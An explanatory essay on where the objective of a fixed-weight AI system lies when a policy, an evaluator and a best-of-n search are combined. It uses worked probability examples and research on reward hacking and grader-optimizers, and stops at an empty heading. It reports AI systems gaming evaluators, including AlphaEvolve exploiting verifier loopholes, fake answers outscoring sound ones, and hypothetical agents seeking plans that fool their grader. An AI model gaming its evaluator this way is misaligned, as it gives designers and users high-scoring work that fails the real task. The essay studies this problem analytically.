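# Whether a fixed-weight AI system's objective lies in its policy, its evaluator or its search procedure

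## The parts of the system, and an example in which more search changes what it produces

Where an AI system's objective lies is a question in AI alignment, the field that tries to get AI systems to pursue what their designers want. The question arises for systems with more than one working part. In a common arrangement, a large language model writes several candidate answers to a request, a second component grades them, and a rule uses the grades to pick the answer to show the user. Engineers can leave every part unchanged and let the system write ten thousand candidates instead of ten. The answers it returns may then differ in kind, and some may be answers the designers would reject. People who agree on all the facts about such a system can still disagree about whether its goal has changed or whether it has only become better at a goal it had all along, because they disagree about which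 part of the system the goal belongs to.

### Policy, evaluator and search procedure

The policy is the model that proposes outputs. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) defines it as a function from a prompt to a probability distribution over responses. A language model may answer the same request differently each time, and the policy gives the probability of each answer it might write.

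The evaluator gives each output a numerical score. It may be a reward model (a network trained to predict which answers people prefer), a verifier that runs tests on a piece of code, or a value function, which estimates how well a half-finished attempt will turn out. The score is distinct from the output's intended quality, which is how good it is by the standard the designers care about, such as whether a proof is correct or advice helps. Huang and colleagues call this standard the true reward. In their formal set-up, the designer does not know it and has to use an imperfect stand-in. Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, also distinguish "proxy" from "true" reward. They attribute the imperfection of proxies partly to the scarcity of good human-labelled data and partly to the difficulty of reducing an aim like safety to a single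 number. The dispute over where the system's objective lies is mainly about outputs on which the score and the intended quality differ.

The search procedure is the rule that uses the policy and the evaluator to produce one final output. Snell, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally Can Be More Effective than Scaling Parameters*, describe the arrangement as a proposer and a verifier. They compare several rules for combining the two, including beam search, in which the verifier scores answers before they are complete. The policy, evaluator and search procedure together make up the composite system.

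The simplest search procedure in wide use is best-of-n, which runs as follows:

1. Draw n outputs from the policy, each independently of the others.
2. Score every one of them with the evaluator.
3. Return the output with the highest score and discard the rest.

No step uses the intended quality or changes the policy or the evaluator. Engineers could design the third step differently. Khalaf and colleagues also study a softer rule, which picks one of the n outputs at random but favors those with higher scores. Using this rule changes the answers the system returns, even with the same policy, evaluator and n.

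Commercial developers use methods closely related to best-of-n. When Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, it reported a score of 77.2% on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of software engineering tasks, without any such search. The same language model reached 82.0% in a "high compute" arrangement that sampled several attempts in parallel, discarded those that broke the visible tests in the code base, and used an internal scoring model to choose among the rest.

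Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve is a more elaborate composite system. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) reports results from using it on 67 mathematical problems. AlphaEvolve maintains a population of computer programs. A language model rewrites some of the better ones, and a fixed piece of code, usually supplied by the user, runs and scores each new program. High-scoring programs become the starting points for the next round.

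### Fixed weights and compute budget

Training sets a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds to any input. A system has fixed weights if these numbers stay the same while it works. Such a system's prompts can still change. AlphaEvolve, for example, adds earlier attempts to its prompts from round to round while its language model's weights stay the same.

The fixed-weight condition excludes systems that train while working on a problem. In *Learning to Discover at Test Time*, Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues (2026) gave a model 50 rounds of training on one problem, with 512 attempts per round and a weight update after each round, so the model that wrote the last attempts was slightly different from the one that wrote the first. *HarnessTTT* (2026) also distinguishes self-improvement methods that change a model's weights from those that keep the model frozen and revise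 something outside it, such as the surrounding code. Fixing the weights simplifies the question because it rules out the possibility that extra training gave the model a new goal.

The compute budget is how much computation the system spends on each output. For best-of-n the natural measure is n, so Huang and colleagues count how many times an algorithm queries the policy and the evaluator. For systems that reason at length or use tools, researchers count tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write. In the main experiment of *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) allowed models between 5 and 30 million tokens per attempt, ten to a thousand times the usual allowance on the benchmarks they used.

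Snell and colleagues point out that a system can use the same compute budget to generate N independent answers, N successive revisions of one answer, or a mixture. "More compute" can therefore mean several different changes to a system. Best-of-n is a convenient example because only n, the number of answers sampled, changes.

### Has the goal changed, or only the success?

Researchers who measure what AI systems can do usually take the second view without saying so. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), the government body where McFadyen and colleagues work, recommends treating a model's capability as a curve over compute rather than a single score. AISI's *More compute, more capability* estimates that raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the length of cybersecurity tasks the best models could complete 80% of the time from about 2 hours to about 14, measured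 by the time a skilled human would need. Researchers interpret this as the models getting better at the same tasks, not as a change in what they were pursuing.

That reading is natural in tests of this kind because the score and the intended result mostly coincide, since the agent either obtains the hidden piece of data or doesn't. It is less natural when search finds outputs that score well but don't achieve the intended result. Georgiev and colleagues report a "cheating phenomenon" in their work with AlphaEvolve, in which the system exploited loopholes in a problem's set-up instead of solving the problem. Some of the loopholes came from verifiers that checked a condition on a whole function, such as being positive everywhere, only at separate points. A function that dips below zero between two of the points would pass. One can describe such a run as a failed attempt at a mathematical construction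 or, equally, as a successful attempt to get a high score from the verifier.

The choice of description matters for testing. If the goal itself varies with the search budget, a developer who examines the system at a small budget examines a different goal from the one it will have in heavy use. If only the system's success at reaching the goal varies, the goal was already there at the small budget, and a good enough examination could in principle have found it, even if the outputs looked harmless.

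### An example with three answers

Suppose a policy responds to a request with a weak answer, a sound one, or a fake one that only looks excellent.

| Answer | Probability per draw | Intended quality | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 0.50 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Sound | 0.49 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Fake | 0.01 | 0 | 1.0 |

The evaluator scores weak and sound answers correctly but wrongly gives fakes the top score. Best-of-n returns a weak answer only if all n draws are weak, which has probability 0.5ⁿ. It returns a sound answer if no draw is a fake and at least one is sound. The probability that no draw is a fake is 0.99ⁿ, and subtracting the case where all are weak gives 0.99ⁿ − 0.5ⁿ. It returns a fake if at least one draw is a fake, which has probability 1 − 0.99ⁿ.

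*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proves the general form of these formulas for any policy with finitely many possible outputs and no tied scores. Let A be the chance that a single draw scores no higher than a given output, and B the chance that it scores lower. Best-of-n then returns that output with probability Aⁿ − Bⁿ. For the sound answer, A is 0.99 and B is 0.5.

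Weighting each answer's quality and score by these probabilities gives the averages:

| n | Weak | Sound | Fake | Mean intended quality | Mean score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.490 | 0.010 | 0.542 | 0.552 |
| 6 | 0.016 | 0.926 | 0.059 | 0.745 | 0.804 |
| 16 | about 0 | 0.851 | 0.149 | 0.681 | 0.830 |
| 100 | about 0 | 0.366 | 0.634 | 0.293 | 0.927 |
| 1000 | about 0 | about 0 | about 1 | about 0 | about 1 |

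Mean intended quality peaks at n = 6, but the mean score keeps rising as n increases. From n = 39 onwards, the system does worse by the designers' standard than it would with a single draw and no search. At n = 69, fake answers overtake sound ones.

Mean intended quality simplifies to 0.8 × 0.99ⁿ − 0.5 × 0.5ⁿ, which shows why it rises and then falls. The subtracted term is the loss from weak answers. It halves with every extra draw, so after about six draws, avoiding weak answers brings almost no further gain. The other term keeps shrinking by one per cent per draw as fakes are selected more often. Mean score simplifies to 1 − 0.2 × 0.99ⁿ − 0.5 × 0.5ⁿ, and it always rises because both subtracted terms shrink. Khalaf and colleagues call the point at which intended quality begins to fall while scores keep rising the hacking threshold, after "reward hacking", the usual name for getting high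 scores by exploiting faults in the evaluator. In the example the threshold is 6.

The parts are the same in every row of the table. Whether n is 1 or 1000, the policy writes a fake once in a hundred draws and the evaluator gives that fake a score of 1.0. Best-of-n can only re-weight what the policy proposes, and it can multiply the probability of any answer by at most n. The evaluator also looks accurate by a common test, used by Huang and colleagues, which takes the average squared gap between score and true reward over the policy's own outputs. That average is only 0.01 here because 99 outputs in 100 have no gap, but search concentrates on the one that does.

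The numbers are invented, but the pattern does not depend on them. Khalaf and colleagues prove that, under fairly common conditions, as n grows the true reward that best-of-n achieves either keeps rising, keeps falling, rises and then falls, or falls and then rises.

Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, work out which of these to expect when answers are simply correct or incorrect. Best-of-n succeeds when the highest-scoring correct draw beats the highest-scoring incorrect one. As the number of draws grows, the result depends less on the typical scores in each group and more on the extreme upper end. If scores in both groups follow a bell curve, the rise and fall appears when correct answers have the higher mean score and incorrect answers have the wider spread. The three-answer example has both features,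 since its incorrect answers, weak and fake together, average about 0.31 against 0.8 for the sound one, yet only an incorrect answer reaches 1.0.

For the bell-curve case Yano and colleagues also give a rough size for the budget at which incorrect answers catch up:

n* = exp( (difference in means)² / (2 × (difference in spreads)²) )

where the spread is the standard deviation. If the means differ by 1 and the spreads by 0.5, n* is about 7. Halve the difference in spreads and it jumps to about 3,000. A developer who tries a few hundred samples and sees steady improvement may therefore be looking at the early part of a curve that turns later, and experimenters have measured curves that do turn, with real reward models.

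### Where the objective lies, and what would put it there

If the objective of the three-answer system lies in its evaluator, the objective is a high score. It is the same at n = 1 and n = 1000, and the larger budget only attains it more often. If the objective lies in the policy, the probabilities 0.50, 0.49 and 0.01 show a system disposed almost entirely towards honest attempts, from which heavy selection has picked out a rare lapse. If the objective lies in the search procedure, it includes the search rule and its n, so the six-draw and thousand-draw systems have different objectives although they share every weight.

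Showing that a system's outputs depend on one part is not enough to show that its objective lies there. *(1D) Ordered Tokens Enable Efficient Test-Time Search* (2026) kept an image generator and the search fixed, swapped in eight different evaluators, and found that searching with each one gave the best results on that evaluator's own measure. But outputs depend on the other parts too. Georgiev and colleagues found that with a cheaper language model AlphaEvolve could not reach the most elaborate constructions on one of their harder problems. If dependence were enough, the objective would lie in all of them at once. Locating it in one part also requires a view about what makes something a system's objective.

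Such a view is an account, which states what would make it true that the objective is in a particular location. Three accounts are relevant to the example.

On the behavioural account, a system's objective is the one that best explains what it does or would do. In this example, a high score fits the outputs at every budget, while high intended quality fits them only at small budgets. On the representational account, the objective is the one encoded inside the system and used to choose outputs. This favours the scores 0.3, 0.8 and 1.0, since the selection step uses them, though the example doesn't specify what the policy encodes when it writes a fake. On the design-intent account, the objective is whatever the makers built, trained or selected the system to achieve, presumably good answers. At n = 1000 the system still has that goal but fails at it nearly every time.

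Two engineers may both place the objective in the evaluator but hold different accounts of why it belongs there. The first places it there because the score predicts the outputs, and the second because the selection step uses the score. Suppose they then discover that the search procedure has always returned the longest answer, and that on every request so far the longest answer has also scored highest. The second engineer will immediately stop placing the objective in the evaluator, because the selection step never used the score. The first has no reason to change position until someone finds a request on which the longest answer does not score highest, or shows what the system would do with such a request.

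People who accept the same account can also disagree about where the objective lies. For example, two people might both think that the system's design determines the location. One might place the objective in the evaluator because the makers trained the reward model to represent their preferences. The other might place it in the policy because the makers had already trained the policy to write good answers and added the search later to improve them a little.

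## The case for the evaluator: one fixed goal, pursued with more or less success

In the three-answer example, mean intended quality rises and then falls as n grows, while the mean score only rises. According to the evaluator view, the system is pursuing a single goal, a high score, with growing skill. With few draws it reaches high scores mostly through sound answers, because those are usually the best-scoring outputs available, but with many draws it finds something that scores higher than they do.

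This explanation needs only one fixed quantity to account for both the rise and the fall in quality. Anyone who says that the system pursued good answers at n = 6 and something else at n = 1000 has to explain how its goal changed while its weights stayed the same. The technical literature often describes best-of-n in a similar way. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), for instance, calls it "a Monte Carlo search for a high-reward output", where "Monte Carlo" means that the search uses random sampling.

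### Why the score always rises

Best-of-n guarantees the rise in score because it returns the highest-scoring of n draws, and an extra draw cannot lower the highest score. *Privacy Without Regret* (2026) gives the probability that the returned output outscores a fresh draw from the policy as n/(n+1). Each of the n+1 draws, counting the fresh one, is equally likely to have the top score, so the fresh draw has it one time in n+1. The returned output therefore outscores the fresh draw with probability 1/2 at n = 1, 2/3 at n = 2 and 0.99 at n = 99, whatever the policy and evaluator, so long as scores don't tie.

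This guarantee is so general that it is weaker evidence than it first appears. If the rule returned the longest of n answers, length would rise with n for the same reason. The rising curve shows what the rule selects for, but it is disputed whether selecting for something is enough to make it the system's goal.

The curve also leaves the size of the scores open. Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, point out that best-of-n uses only the order in which the evaluator ranks outputs. The fake answer's score could be 0.81 or a million instead of 1.0, and the system would return exactly the same answers. So a defender of the evaluator should probably say that the goal of a best-of-n system is an ordering of outputs. (Under the softer rule, which only favours higher scores, the sizes matter again.)

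An inaccurate evaluator therefore need not do any harm. Whether it does depends on where in the ranking its errors fall. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) describes an evaluator that overrates every output by the same amount. Its ranking is still correct, so extra samples cause no systematic decline in quality.

### When intended quality turns

Researchers measured the rise and fall before they had much theory about it. The paper usually cited for these early measurements is *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2023), by Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton. They used one "gold" reward model to stand in for true quality and trained other reward models on its preferences, so they could track both the gold score and the trained models' scores as optimization increased.

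Khalaf and colleagues define the hacking threshold for best-of-n and any other search method with an adjustable strength, provided that increasing the strength raises the expected score and moves the outputs further from what the policy would produce alone. They compare reward hacking to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder is often the one who most overestimated the item's value. Similarly, the top-scoring output of many is often one that the evaluator overrated.

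Their main theorem concerns the shape of the true-reward curve. They replace each score with its percentile u among the policy's outputs, so that u = 0.9 means that 90% of draws score lower. Best-of-n then returns an output at percentile u with probability density n·uⁿ⁻¹. The theorem has two conditions:

- Between any two budgets, the larger one must favour an output more strongly the higher it scores. For best-of-n the ratio of the two densities is (n₂/n₁)·u^(n₂−n₁), which increases with u.
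- When the budget grows slightly, the proportional change in an output's probability must also increase with its score. For best-of-n this change is 1/n + ln u.

The second expression is positive for outputs that gain probability from more search, which are those above u = e^(−1/n). This threshold is about 0.37 at n = 1, 0.90 at n = 10 and 0.99 at n = 100. At first, extra draws move probability from the worst-scoring 37% of outputs to all the others. By n = 100, they move it from the bottom 99% to the top 1%. Whether further search helps then depends almost entirely on how well the evaluator ranks outputs within that top 1%.

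The curve can turn more than once, contrary to Khalaf and colleagues' conclusion that, for any bounded true reward, it either moves in one direction or turns exactly once. Suppose outputs are good if their scores lie in the bottom 37% or between the 90.5th and 99.9th percentiles, and worthless otherwise. The chance that best-of-n returns a good one is 0.999ⁿ − 0.905ⁿ + 0.37ⁿ. This is 0.46 at n = 1, 0.31 at n = 3, 0.92 at n = 30 and 0.05 at n = 3000, so the curve turns twice. For best-of-n, their conclusion does hold if intended quality, plotted against score, turns at most once. The three-answer example meets this condition, because its quality rises from 0.3 to 0.8 and then falls to 0 as the score increases.

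Within that limit, the curve can take one of four shapes, depending on how quality changes with score at the two ends of the range.

| Regime | Among the lowest scores, quality | Among the highest scores, quality | True reward as search increases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monotonic improvement | rises | rises | rises |
| Reward hacking | rises | falls | rises, then falls |
| Reward grokking | falls | rises | falls, then rises |
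| Immediate decline | falls | falls | falls |

Since n starts at 1, a real system can fail to show the first part of its curve. If quality peaks at the 10th percentile of scores, for example, best-of-n does worse from the second draw onwards.

The score rises in all four regimes, which supports the evaluator view. Someone who infers the goal from the quality of the outputs would have to say that the goal changed partway through two of the regimes and stayed constant in the others. Yet the four systems can share a policy, a search rule and even an evaluator, and differ only in which outputs their designers value.

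Khalaf and colleagues also ran two experiments. In the first, they took 60,000 responses to a single summarization prompt and set true reward equal to the score, except among the highest-scoring responses, where they made it fall as the score rose. True reward climbed and then collapsed. Because they had built in the decline, this experiment illustrates the theorem more than it tests it. The second experiment followed Gao's design. They trained small reward models on 10,000 to 80,000 comparisons labelled by a gold model, in some runs with 25% label noise, and scored 12,600 responses to each of 800 prompts. Hacking appeared in some of these runs even though they had not built it in. But the "true" reward was still another network's score, so the result can't show that quality as people judge it would start to fall at the same point.

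### Correct and incorrect answers

Math problems avoid that difficulty because their final answers are right or wrong. Huang and colleagues ran best-of-n on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, with a 1.4-billion-parameter reward model called OASST. As n increased, accuracy rose and then fell, while the reward model's score kept rising.

Their theory describes this as a trade-off. They compare best-of-n with some better policy, and show that its expected shortfall in true reward is at most, up to a constant factor,

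R·C·log(R/ε)/n + √(n·ε²)

where R is the largest possible reward and ε² is the evaluator's average squared error on the policy's outputs. C is the coverage coefficient, which measures how thinly the policy covers the answers that the better policy would give. If the better policy always gave the sound answer in the three-answer example, C would be 1/0.49, or about 2. If the policy wrote sound answers once in a thousand draws, C would be 1000.

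The first term shrinks with more draws because a good answer is more likely to turn up. The second grows because more draws also reach rare outputs that the evaluator scores incorrectly. Huang and colleagues prove that in some cases this growth is real and not just the result of a loose bound. A policy with poor coverage therefore needs a large n to do well, but the evaluator's errors matter most when n is large.

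The fall also occurs when Sriraman and Block measure success by how often the returned answer is truly better than a plain draw, rather than by averaging numerical rewards that nobody observes. By this measure, best-of-n makes the best possible use of its samples when n is well chosen, but it still suffers from hacking when n is too large.

Yano and colleagues analyze the start and end of the curve separately. Let p be the chance that a draw is correct and q the chance that a correct answer outscores an incorrect one. Going from one draw to two changes accuracy by p(1−p)(2q−1), so the second draw helps whenever q is above one half. The limit for large n does not depend on q, because only the highest scores matter there. In the three-answer example, q is 0.98, yet the share of sound answers goes to zero as n grows.

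Yano and colleagues also scored 10,000 responses for each of 2,878 pairings of a problem with a language model. Correct answers scored higher on average, but in most settings the scores of incorrect answers were more spread out. Under their bell-curve model, this combination leads to hacking. On the evaluator view, one unchanging ranking produces both the early success and the later failure. However, these can't be predicted from the ranking alone, because the score distributions also depend on which policy generates the answers. A different policy with the same evaluator could produce a different curve.

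### Replacing the evaluator

If the goal lies in the evaluator, engineers should be able to give a system a new goal by replacing that one part. Alignment researchers call this retargeting the search.

In the three-answer example, if the fake's score changes from 1.0 to 0 and everything else stays the same, best-of-n returns a sound answer whenever it draws one, which happens with probability 1 − 0.51ⁿ. With a thousand draws, the system goes from nearly always returning the fake to nearly always returning a sound answer. If the evaluator instead gives weak answers the top score, the system returns a weak answer 99.9% of the time at n = 10.

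If retraining the policy halves the probability of a fake to 0.005, the thousand-draw system still returns fakes more than 99% of the time. The evaluator determines whether fakes can make up most of what the system returns, while the policy only affects how many draws that takes. The exception is a policy that never writes fakes, but a language model seldom gives any output a probability of exactly zero.

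Real systems respond in a similar way. Huang and colleagues tested four reward models on GSM8K, keeping the policy and a budget of 8,192 samples fixed. Compared with the policy alone, best-of-n lowered accuracy by 5.6% with the OASST reward model and raised it by 4.1%, 12.1% and 13.1% with the three larger reward models.

Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, made a smaller change to the evaluator. They trained a second network to predict the reward model's internal activations on ordinary answers from the policy. This network predicts badly when an answer is unusual, so they used its error to measure how far to distrust the score. They subtracted a multiple of the error from the score and picked the answer with the highest result, as before. They also tried selecting by the error alone, which returned the answer that looked most typical. The table gives the percentage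 of problems solved, first at the best budget and then at n = 512.

| Evaluator | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BigBench-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 79.3, then 71.5 | 11.5, then 8.5 | 17.3, then 1.7 |
| Reward model minus penalty | 82.6, then 81.1 | 12.3, then 10.1 | 18.5, then 11.0 |
| Penalty alone | 81.3, then 80.3 | 13.6, then 11.9 | 22.9, then 22.1 |

Changing the score while keeping the policy and the search rule fixed removed most of the decline on GSM8K, as the evaluator view predicts. But the penalty in the new score comes from a network trained on the policy's own answers, so the evaluator now includes information about the policy. Someone who places the objective in the policy could therefore cite the same numbers.

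The evaluator view oddly implies that the goal of the system in the last row is typicality, with correct answers as a by-product, even though that system solves more problems than the plain reward model on all three benchmarks. On this view, a system's success at serving its designers' aim is not evidence that it shares that aim.

### Heuristics that serve only one goal

Best-of-n is unusually easy to retarget because its search is crude. An efficient search relies on heuristics, shortcuts that narrow the search, which often suit only one goal.

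The chess engine Stockfish is the standard example. It combines a general search through possible moves with many specialized rules for judging which moves are likely to win. If its programmers wanted it to finish each game with as many pawns as possible, they would have to change more than the final score. The rules for spotting winning moves would no longer speed up the search, and the endgame tables, which store precomputed results for positions with few pieces, would need to be computed again. GNU's *Evaluation function*, a page in the manual for another chess program, shows how closely search and evaluation mix. It lists the value of the pieces as part of the evaluation function, along with rules for skipping some moves and for examining others late, including "bad captures", which are bad only relative to the aim of winning.

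The objection is that part of the goal therefore lies outside the evaluator. A defender can answer that heuristics only affect how well the engine pursues its goal, and that the altered Stockfish would still have pawns as its goal but pursue them clumsily. This seems right for rules that only change the order in which the engine examines moves, since with enough time it examines the same moves and makes the same choice. The answer is less convincing for rules that discard moves. If the engine throws out every move of some kind because such moves rarely win, it will never play one, however many pawns it would save, and its choices will keep reflecting the old goal no matter how much time it has.

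Another reply is that the problem is smaller than it seems, because some heuristics depend on the surroundings and not on the goal. In a maze, for example, a program can roughly estimate the distance to any destination by ignoring the walls and measuring in a straight line. If a system can generate heuristics this way whenever it receives a new target, only the target needs replacing. But training is unlikely to produce such a system if it only ever has to serve one goal, since specialized shortcuts are usually much faster and training rewards speed when compute is limited.

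In a system built around a language model, the policy takes over much of the heuristics' role of narrowing the search. Even a search that compares a million plans leaves out almost all possible plans, and the policy determines which million it compares. If only one in a billion of the policy's samples is a plan that a new evaluator favours, best-of-n needs about a billion samples to find one. Retargeting the system by changing its evaluator is then useless in practice, though possible in principle. How much this weakens the case for locating the objective in the evaluator depends on whether a strong tendency to propose certain plans is itself a kind of goal.

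### Small budgets and outputs that nobody samples

At n = 1 the evaluator has no influence, because the system returns the only answer it has. Engineers could reverse every score without changing any output. Even at large budgets, much of the evaluator's ranking goes unused. Suppose the evaluator gives its highest score to a meaningless string that the policy writes once in a trillion draws. The thousand-draw system would return that string about once in a billion requests. The evaluator view seems to imply that producing this string is the system's goal, though probably no user will ever see it.

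The natural reply is that a system can have a goal without achieving it. A beginner at chess may go months without giving checkmate and still be trying to, because they would play the mating move if they noticed it. Similarly, the selection step would return the string if it ever appeared among the draws.

If the goal covers outputs that never appear, as that reply holds, then nobody can infer it from the outputs that do appear, because countless evaluators would have led to the same ones. Huang and colleagues note that it may be impossible in practice to know the budget at which over-optimization begins, especially for a single prompt. On the evaluator view, a tester would do better to examine the evaluator directly by searching for bad outputs that it scores highly, including ones the policy has not yet written. This advice is useful, but it implies that watching the system at ordinary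 budgets does not reveal its goal.

The reply also fits n = 1 badly. The beginner is already looking for mate, whereas a system that draws only one answer compares nothing. It would select the higher-scoring answer only if someone changed its search procedure to draw at least two. If what a system would do after such a change is enough to give it a goal, a bare language model already has the goal of every evaluator that anyone might attach to it, since it too would return high-scoring answers after the right additions. A defender could require that at least two candidates compete, but then the goal first appears at n = 2, and its existence depends on a setting of the search procedure. Alternatively, the defender could hold that the evaluator contains the system's goal even when its scores don't affect which answer is returned. That works only if the score expresses a preference. If the score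 is an estimate of quality, a fake that scores 1.0 is a mistake by the system's own standard.

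## The case for the policy: values as what generates proposals, not what grades them

If a score is only an estimate, the goal it serves must lie elsewhere. Someone who wants diamonds and relies on an appraiser will regard a high appraisal of a glass stone as a mistake, while someone who wants high appraisals won't. Alex Turner, an alignment researcher, built an argument on this difference in a 2022 series of essays. The essays are about how to motivate advanced agents, not about best-of-n, but his account of values gives a reason to look for a system's objective in whatever produces its proposals.

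### Wanting diamonds and wanting high evaluations

Turner starts from a recurring design in proposals for safe AI. An actor proposes plans, and a grader predicts how many diamonds each plan would yield. The designers try to build a good grader and train the actor to look for plans the grader will rate highly. Turner objects that even if the training works, the actor pursues high ratings, and pursues diamonds only as a way of getting them. He calls such an agent a grader-optimizer. If some plan would fool the grader into giving it a higher rating than any honest plan for making diamonds could get, the agent has good reason to look for that plan.

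Turner thinks this is more than a case of a slightly wrong target. If two people obsessed with diamonds, one preferring pink stones and the other white, became superintelligent, he expects both would still produce diamonds. He doesn't expect the same of a superintelligent agent that wants high diamond evaluations.

The claim is about what motivates the finished agent. Developers can use grades during training without producing a grader-optimizer, because rewards shape an agent's habits of thought without necessarily making it want the rewards. A grader-optimizer also need not tamper with its grader. If it graded plans by how highly Albert Einstein would have rated them after long thought, it could not influence him, but it could still search for plans that would have fooled him.

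Turner's main illustration is a mother whose son is misbehaving at school. She can change what he cares about in one of two ways. "Evaluation-child" cares about doing what his mother would evaluate as working hard and behaving well, while "value-child" cares about working hard and behaving well. At first they act alike. Then evaluation-child gets better at modelling his mother and finds that plans involving the gym teacher, on whom she has a crush, get slightly higher marks than they deserve, so he spends more time near the gym teacher. Much later he finds that a strange pattern of scribbles on a blackboard would make his model of her return a rating of ten million instead of the usual eight or nine. Value-child has no reason to draw the scribbles, since drawing them isn't hard work.

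Value-child still evaluates plans, as everyone does. Turner gives the example of choosing among five ways to spend a day with his brother by asking which sounds the most fun. This doesn't make him a grader-optimizer, because he uses the grade to find a fun day. He would be one if his only aim were to find the plan that he would rate as the most fun. Unlike Turner, a grader-optimizer would choose a plan that it expected to be dull if considering the plan would somehow trick it into giving the highest rating.

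One commenter on the essays explained the difference by what an agent thinks about. People almost by definition do what strikes them as a good idea, but few spend their time working out how to make things strike them as good ideas. An internal evaluation determines the choice in both cases, but the person aims for a favorable evaluation only in the second.

### Values that steer a search

Turner uses "value" to mean an influence on decisions in some range of situations. Someone who values candy has thousands of small dispositions, such as reaching for it when it comes into view or planning to get some when hungry. A person who lost one of these dispositions would still value candy. The dispositions need not rank all possible outcomes, and there may be no quantity in the person's head to maximize, so Turner regards "maximize my candy value" as a confusion.

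Turner concludes from this that values don't need to withstand adversarial inputs, meaning inputs that exploit a flaw in whatever judges them. A grader must withstand them because a grader-optimizer's search is directed at the grader's errors, and one badly overrated plan among an enormous number can be enough to make it fail. Values direct the search rather than being the quantity it tries to maximize. Turner admits that value-child can make serious mistakes, and might, for example, read some popular neuroscience and ask a friend to operate on his brain to make him more hardworking. But value-child isn't looking for mistakes, and if he can reflect on his own thinking, he will avoid lines of thought that he expects to mislead him.

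Another commenter thought this picture suited immature minds better than mature ones. Suppose someone averse to spiders bets that they can sleep in a haunted house. Nothing in the plan brings spiders to mind, so the aversion doesn't stop them. If they had worked out that they dislike spiders, they could have checked whether the plan involved any. The commenter expected capable agents to work out what all their dispositions are for and then pursue those ends explicitly, which would give the search a target again. A defender of Turner's view replied that checking for spiders changes nothing unless the old aversion then makes the person drop the plan. The defender also doubted that planning needs a separate planner, since a language model like GPT plans by running the same network repeatedly, with its outputs fed back in as inputs.

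Turner also sketched a program for an agent that values diamonds:

1. Start with the plan of doing nothing, and score its predicted consequences by how strongly they appeal to the agent's concern for diamonds.
2. Generate five modifications of the current plan.
3. Adopt the first one that scores higher, and return to step 2.
4. When no modification helps, carry out the plan.

Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, was puzzled that the program didn't count as a grader-optimizer, since it has a proposer, an evaluator and a rule that keeps whatever scores higher. Turner first answered that it would become one if the component that scores diamonds were replaced by one that scores the diamond-scorer's output. Shah pointed out that, after this change, the agent would still be choosing plans by the output of some predictive model, in the same loop.

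Turner's second answer, the one that matters for locating the objective, is that the proposals would differ too. If past rewards came from making diamonds, they have tuned the generator in step 2 to suggest ways of making diamonds, whereas if they came from getting a high number out of a diamond-grader, the generator will readily suggest studying the grader's code. Similarly, an animal-welfare activist and a businessman think of different plans as well as rating plans differently. Turner concluded that one shouldn't treat an agent as a generator and a grader that can be swapped independently, because its history has shaped both. He also conceded that he had no definition of "grader-optimizer" that fully captured the distinction he wanted.

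### Shah's replies

Shah accepted that systems which search widely and carry out the highest-scoring plan face the danger Turner described, but he doubted that the alternative avoids it. He argued that any AI capable enough to be useful will act on strongly selected plans, whatever its inner workings. In nearly every proposal, people supply information about what is good, and some process uses it to influence which plans are selected. If that process goes slightly wrong, the selection favours something slightly different from what people wanted. The result is a fooled grader in a grader-optimizer, or the wrong values in an agent like value-child.

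He described "almost-value-child", who values doing challenging things that require hard work, and who enrols in harder and harder courses and gets worse and worse grades. A developer could produce something similar by mistaking pictures of diamonds for real ones and rewarding an AI for a plan that made them. Or the developer might reward thoughts about pretty, transparent rocks, which lead to diamonds during training, and later find that the AI is filling the universe with clear quartz.

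Turner replied that values can be imperfect without disaster, as the candy example suggests. But Shah was worried about dispositions that push towards the wrong thing, rather than one missing disposition out of thousands, since on Turner's own account dispositions do the optimizing. Shah seems right about this, because a system that can tolerate missing dispositions can still go wrong if the ones it has are misdirected. Tolerance of missing pieces isn't special to values either. The commenter who distinguished the two kinds of evaluation observed that a grader that averaged a billion stored patterns could also lose a few without much effect.

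Turner also argued that an agent with slightly wrong values has no interest in the gap between its values and ours. A child who likes mocha isn't searching for ways to differ from a parent who likes latte. Shah made a parallel point about grader-optimizers in a related exchange. An agent that wants high diamond evaluations has no interest in widening the gap between evaluations and diamonds, and the damage comes from its indifference to that gap.

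Shah argued that considering only two or three plans, as people usually do, does not in itself make an agent safer, because those plans are not random sequences of actions. If the agent's values selected them, safety depends on whether those values are right. If nothing selected them strongly, the agent probably isn't very capable.

A third participant in the discussion thought that Turner and Shah were partly answering different questions. One is how an agent's cognition works, for example whether it chooses plans because they lead to diamonds or because a grader will rate them highly. The other is how the agent came to work that way. Turner's essay was about the first question, while almost-value-child is a case where the process that shaped the agent failed, which can happen with any design. On this view, the designers of a grader-optimizer must give it the intended motive and also build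 a grader it can't exploit, whereas an agent with direct values needs only the intended motive.

Shah thought both problems came from the difficulty of judging an AI's plans accurately. He argued that trainers need accurate judgments to reward the right thoughts and instil the right values, but if they can make such judgments, they already have a robust grader. He called the argument loose, since a solution that is 80% good might be enough for instilling values, while a grader needs one that is over 99% good. He also saw an advantage in graders when people don't yet know what they want, because a grader can favour plans that help them find out. He concluded only that it is unclear which design is more promising.

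For a system with frozen weights, how its cognition came about is already settled, so most of Shah's replies don't refute the policy view's claim about where the objective is located. Almost-value-child has a bad goal, but that goal is in the same place as value-child's. The point about two or three plans supports the policy view. If a short list of proposals is already strongly selected, the selection happened before any evaluator scored the list, and its results are in whatever generated the proposals.

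### A frozen policy inside best-of-n

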